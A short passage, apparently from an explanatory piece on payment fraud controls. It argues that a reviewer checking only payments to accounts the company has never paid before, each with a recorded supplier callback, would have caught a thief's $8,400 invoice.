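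She can do more with a shorter list that shows only payments to accounts the company has never paid before. The 600 orders from new suppliers and 300 changes of bank details produce, at most, about four of these payments a day. The system shows her each one with the accounts department's note of its phone call to the supplier. She can check four notes in a few minutes and hold any payment that lacks one. The thief's $8,400 invoice would have been on that list with no phone call recorded.
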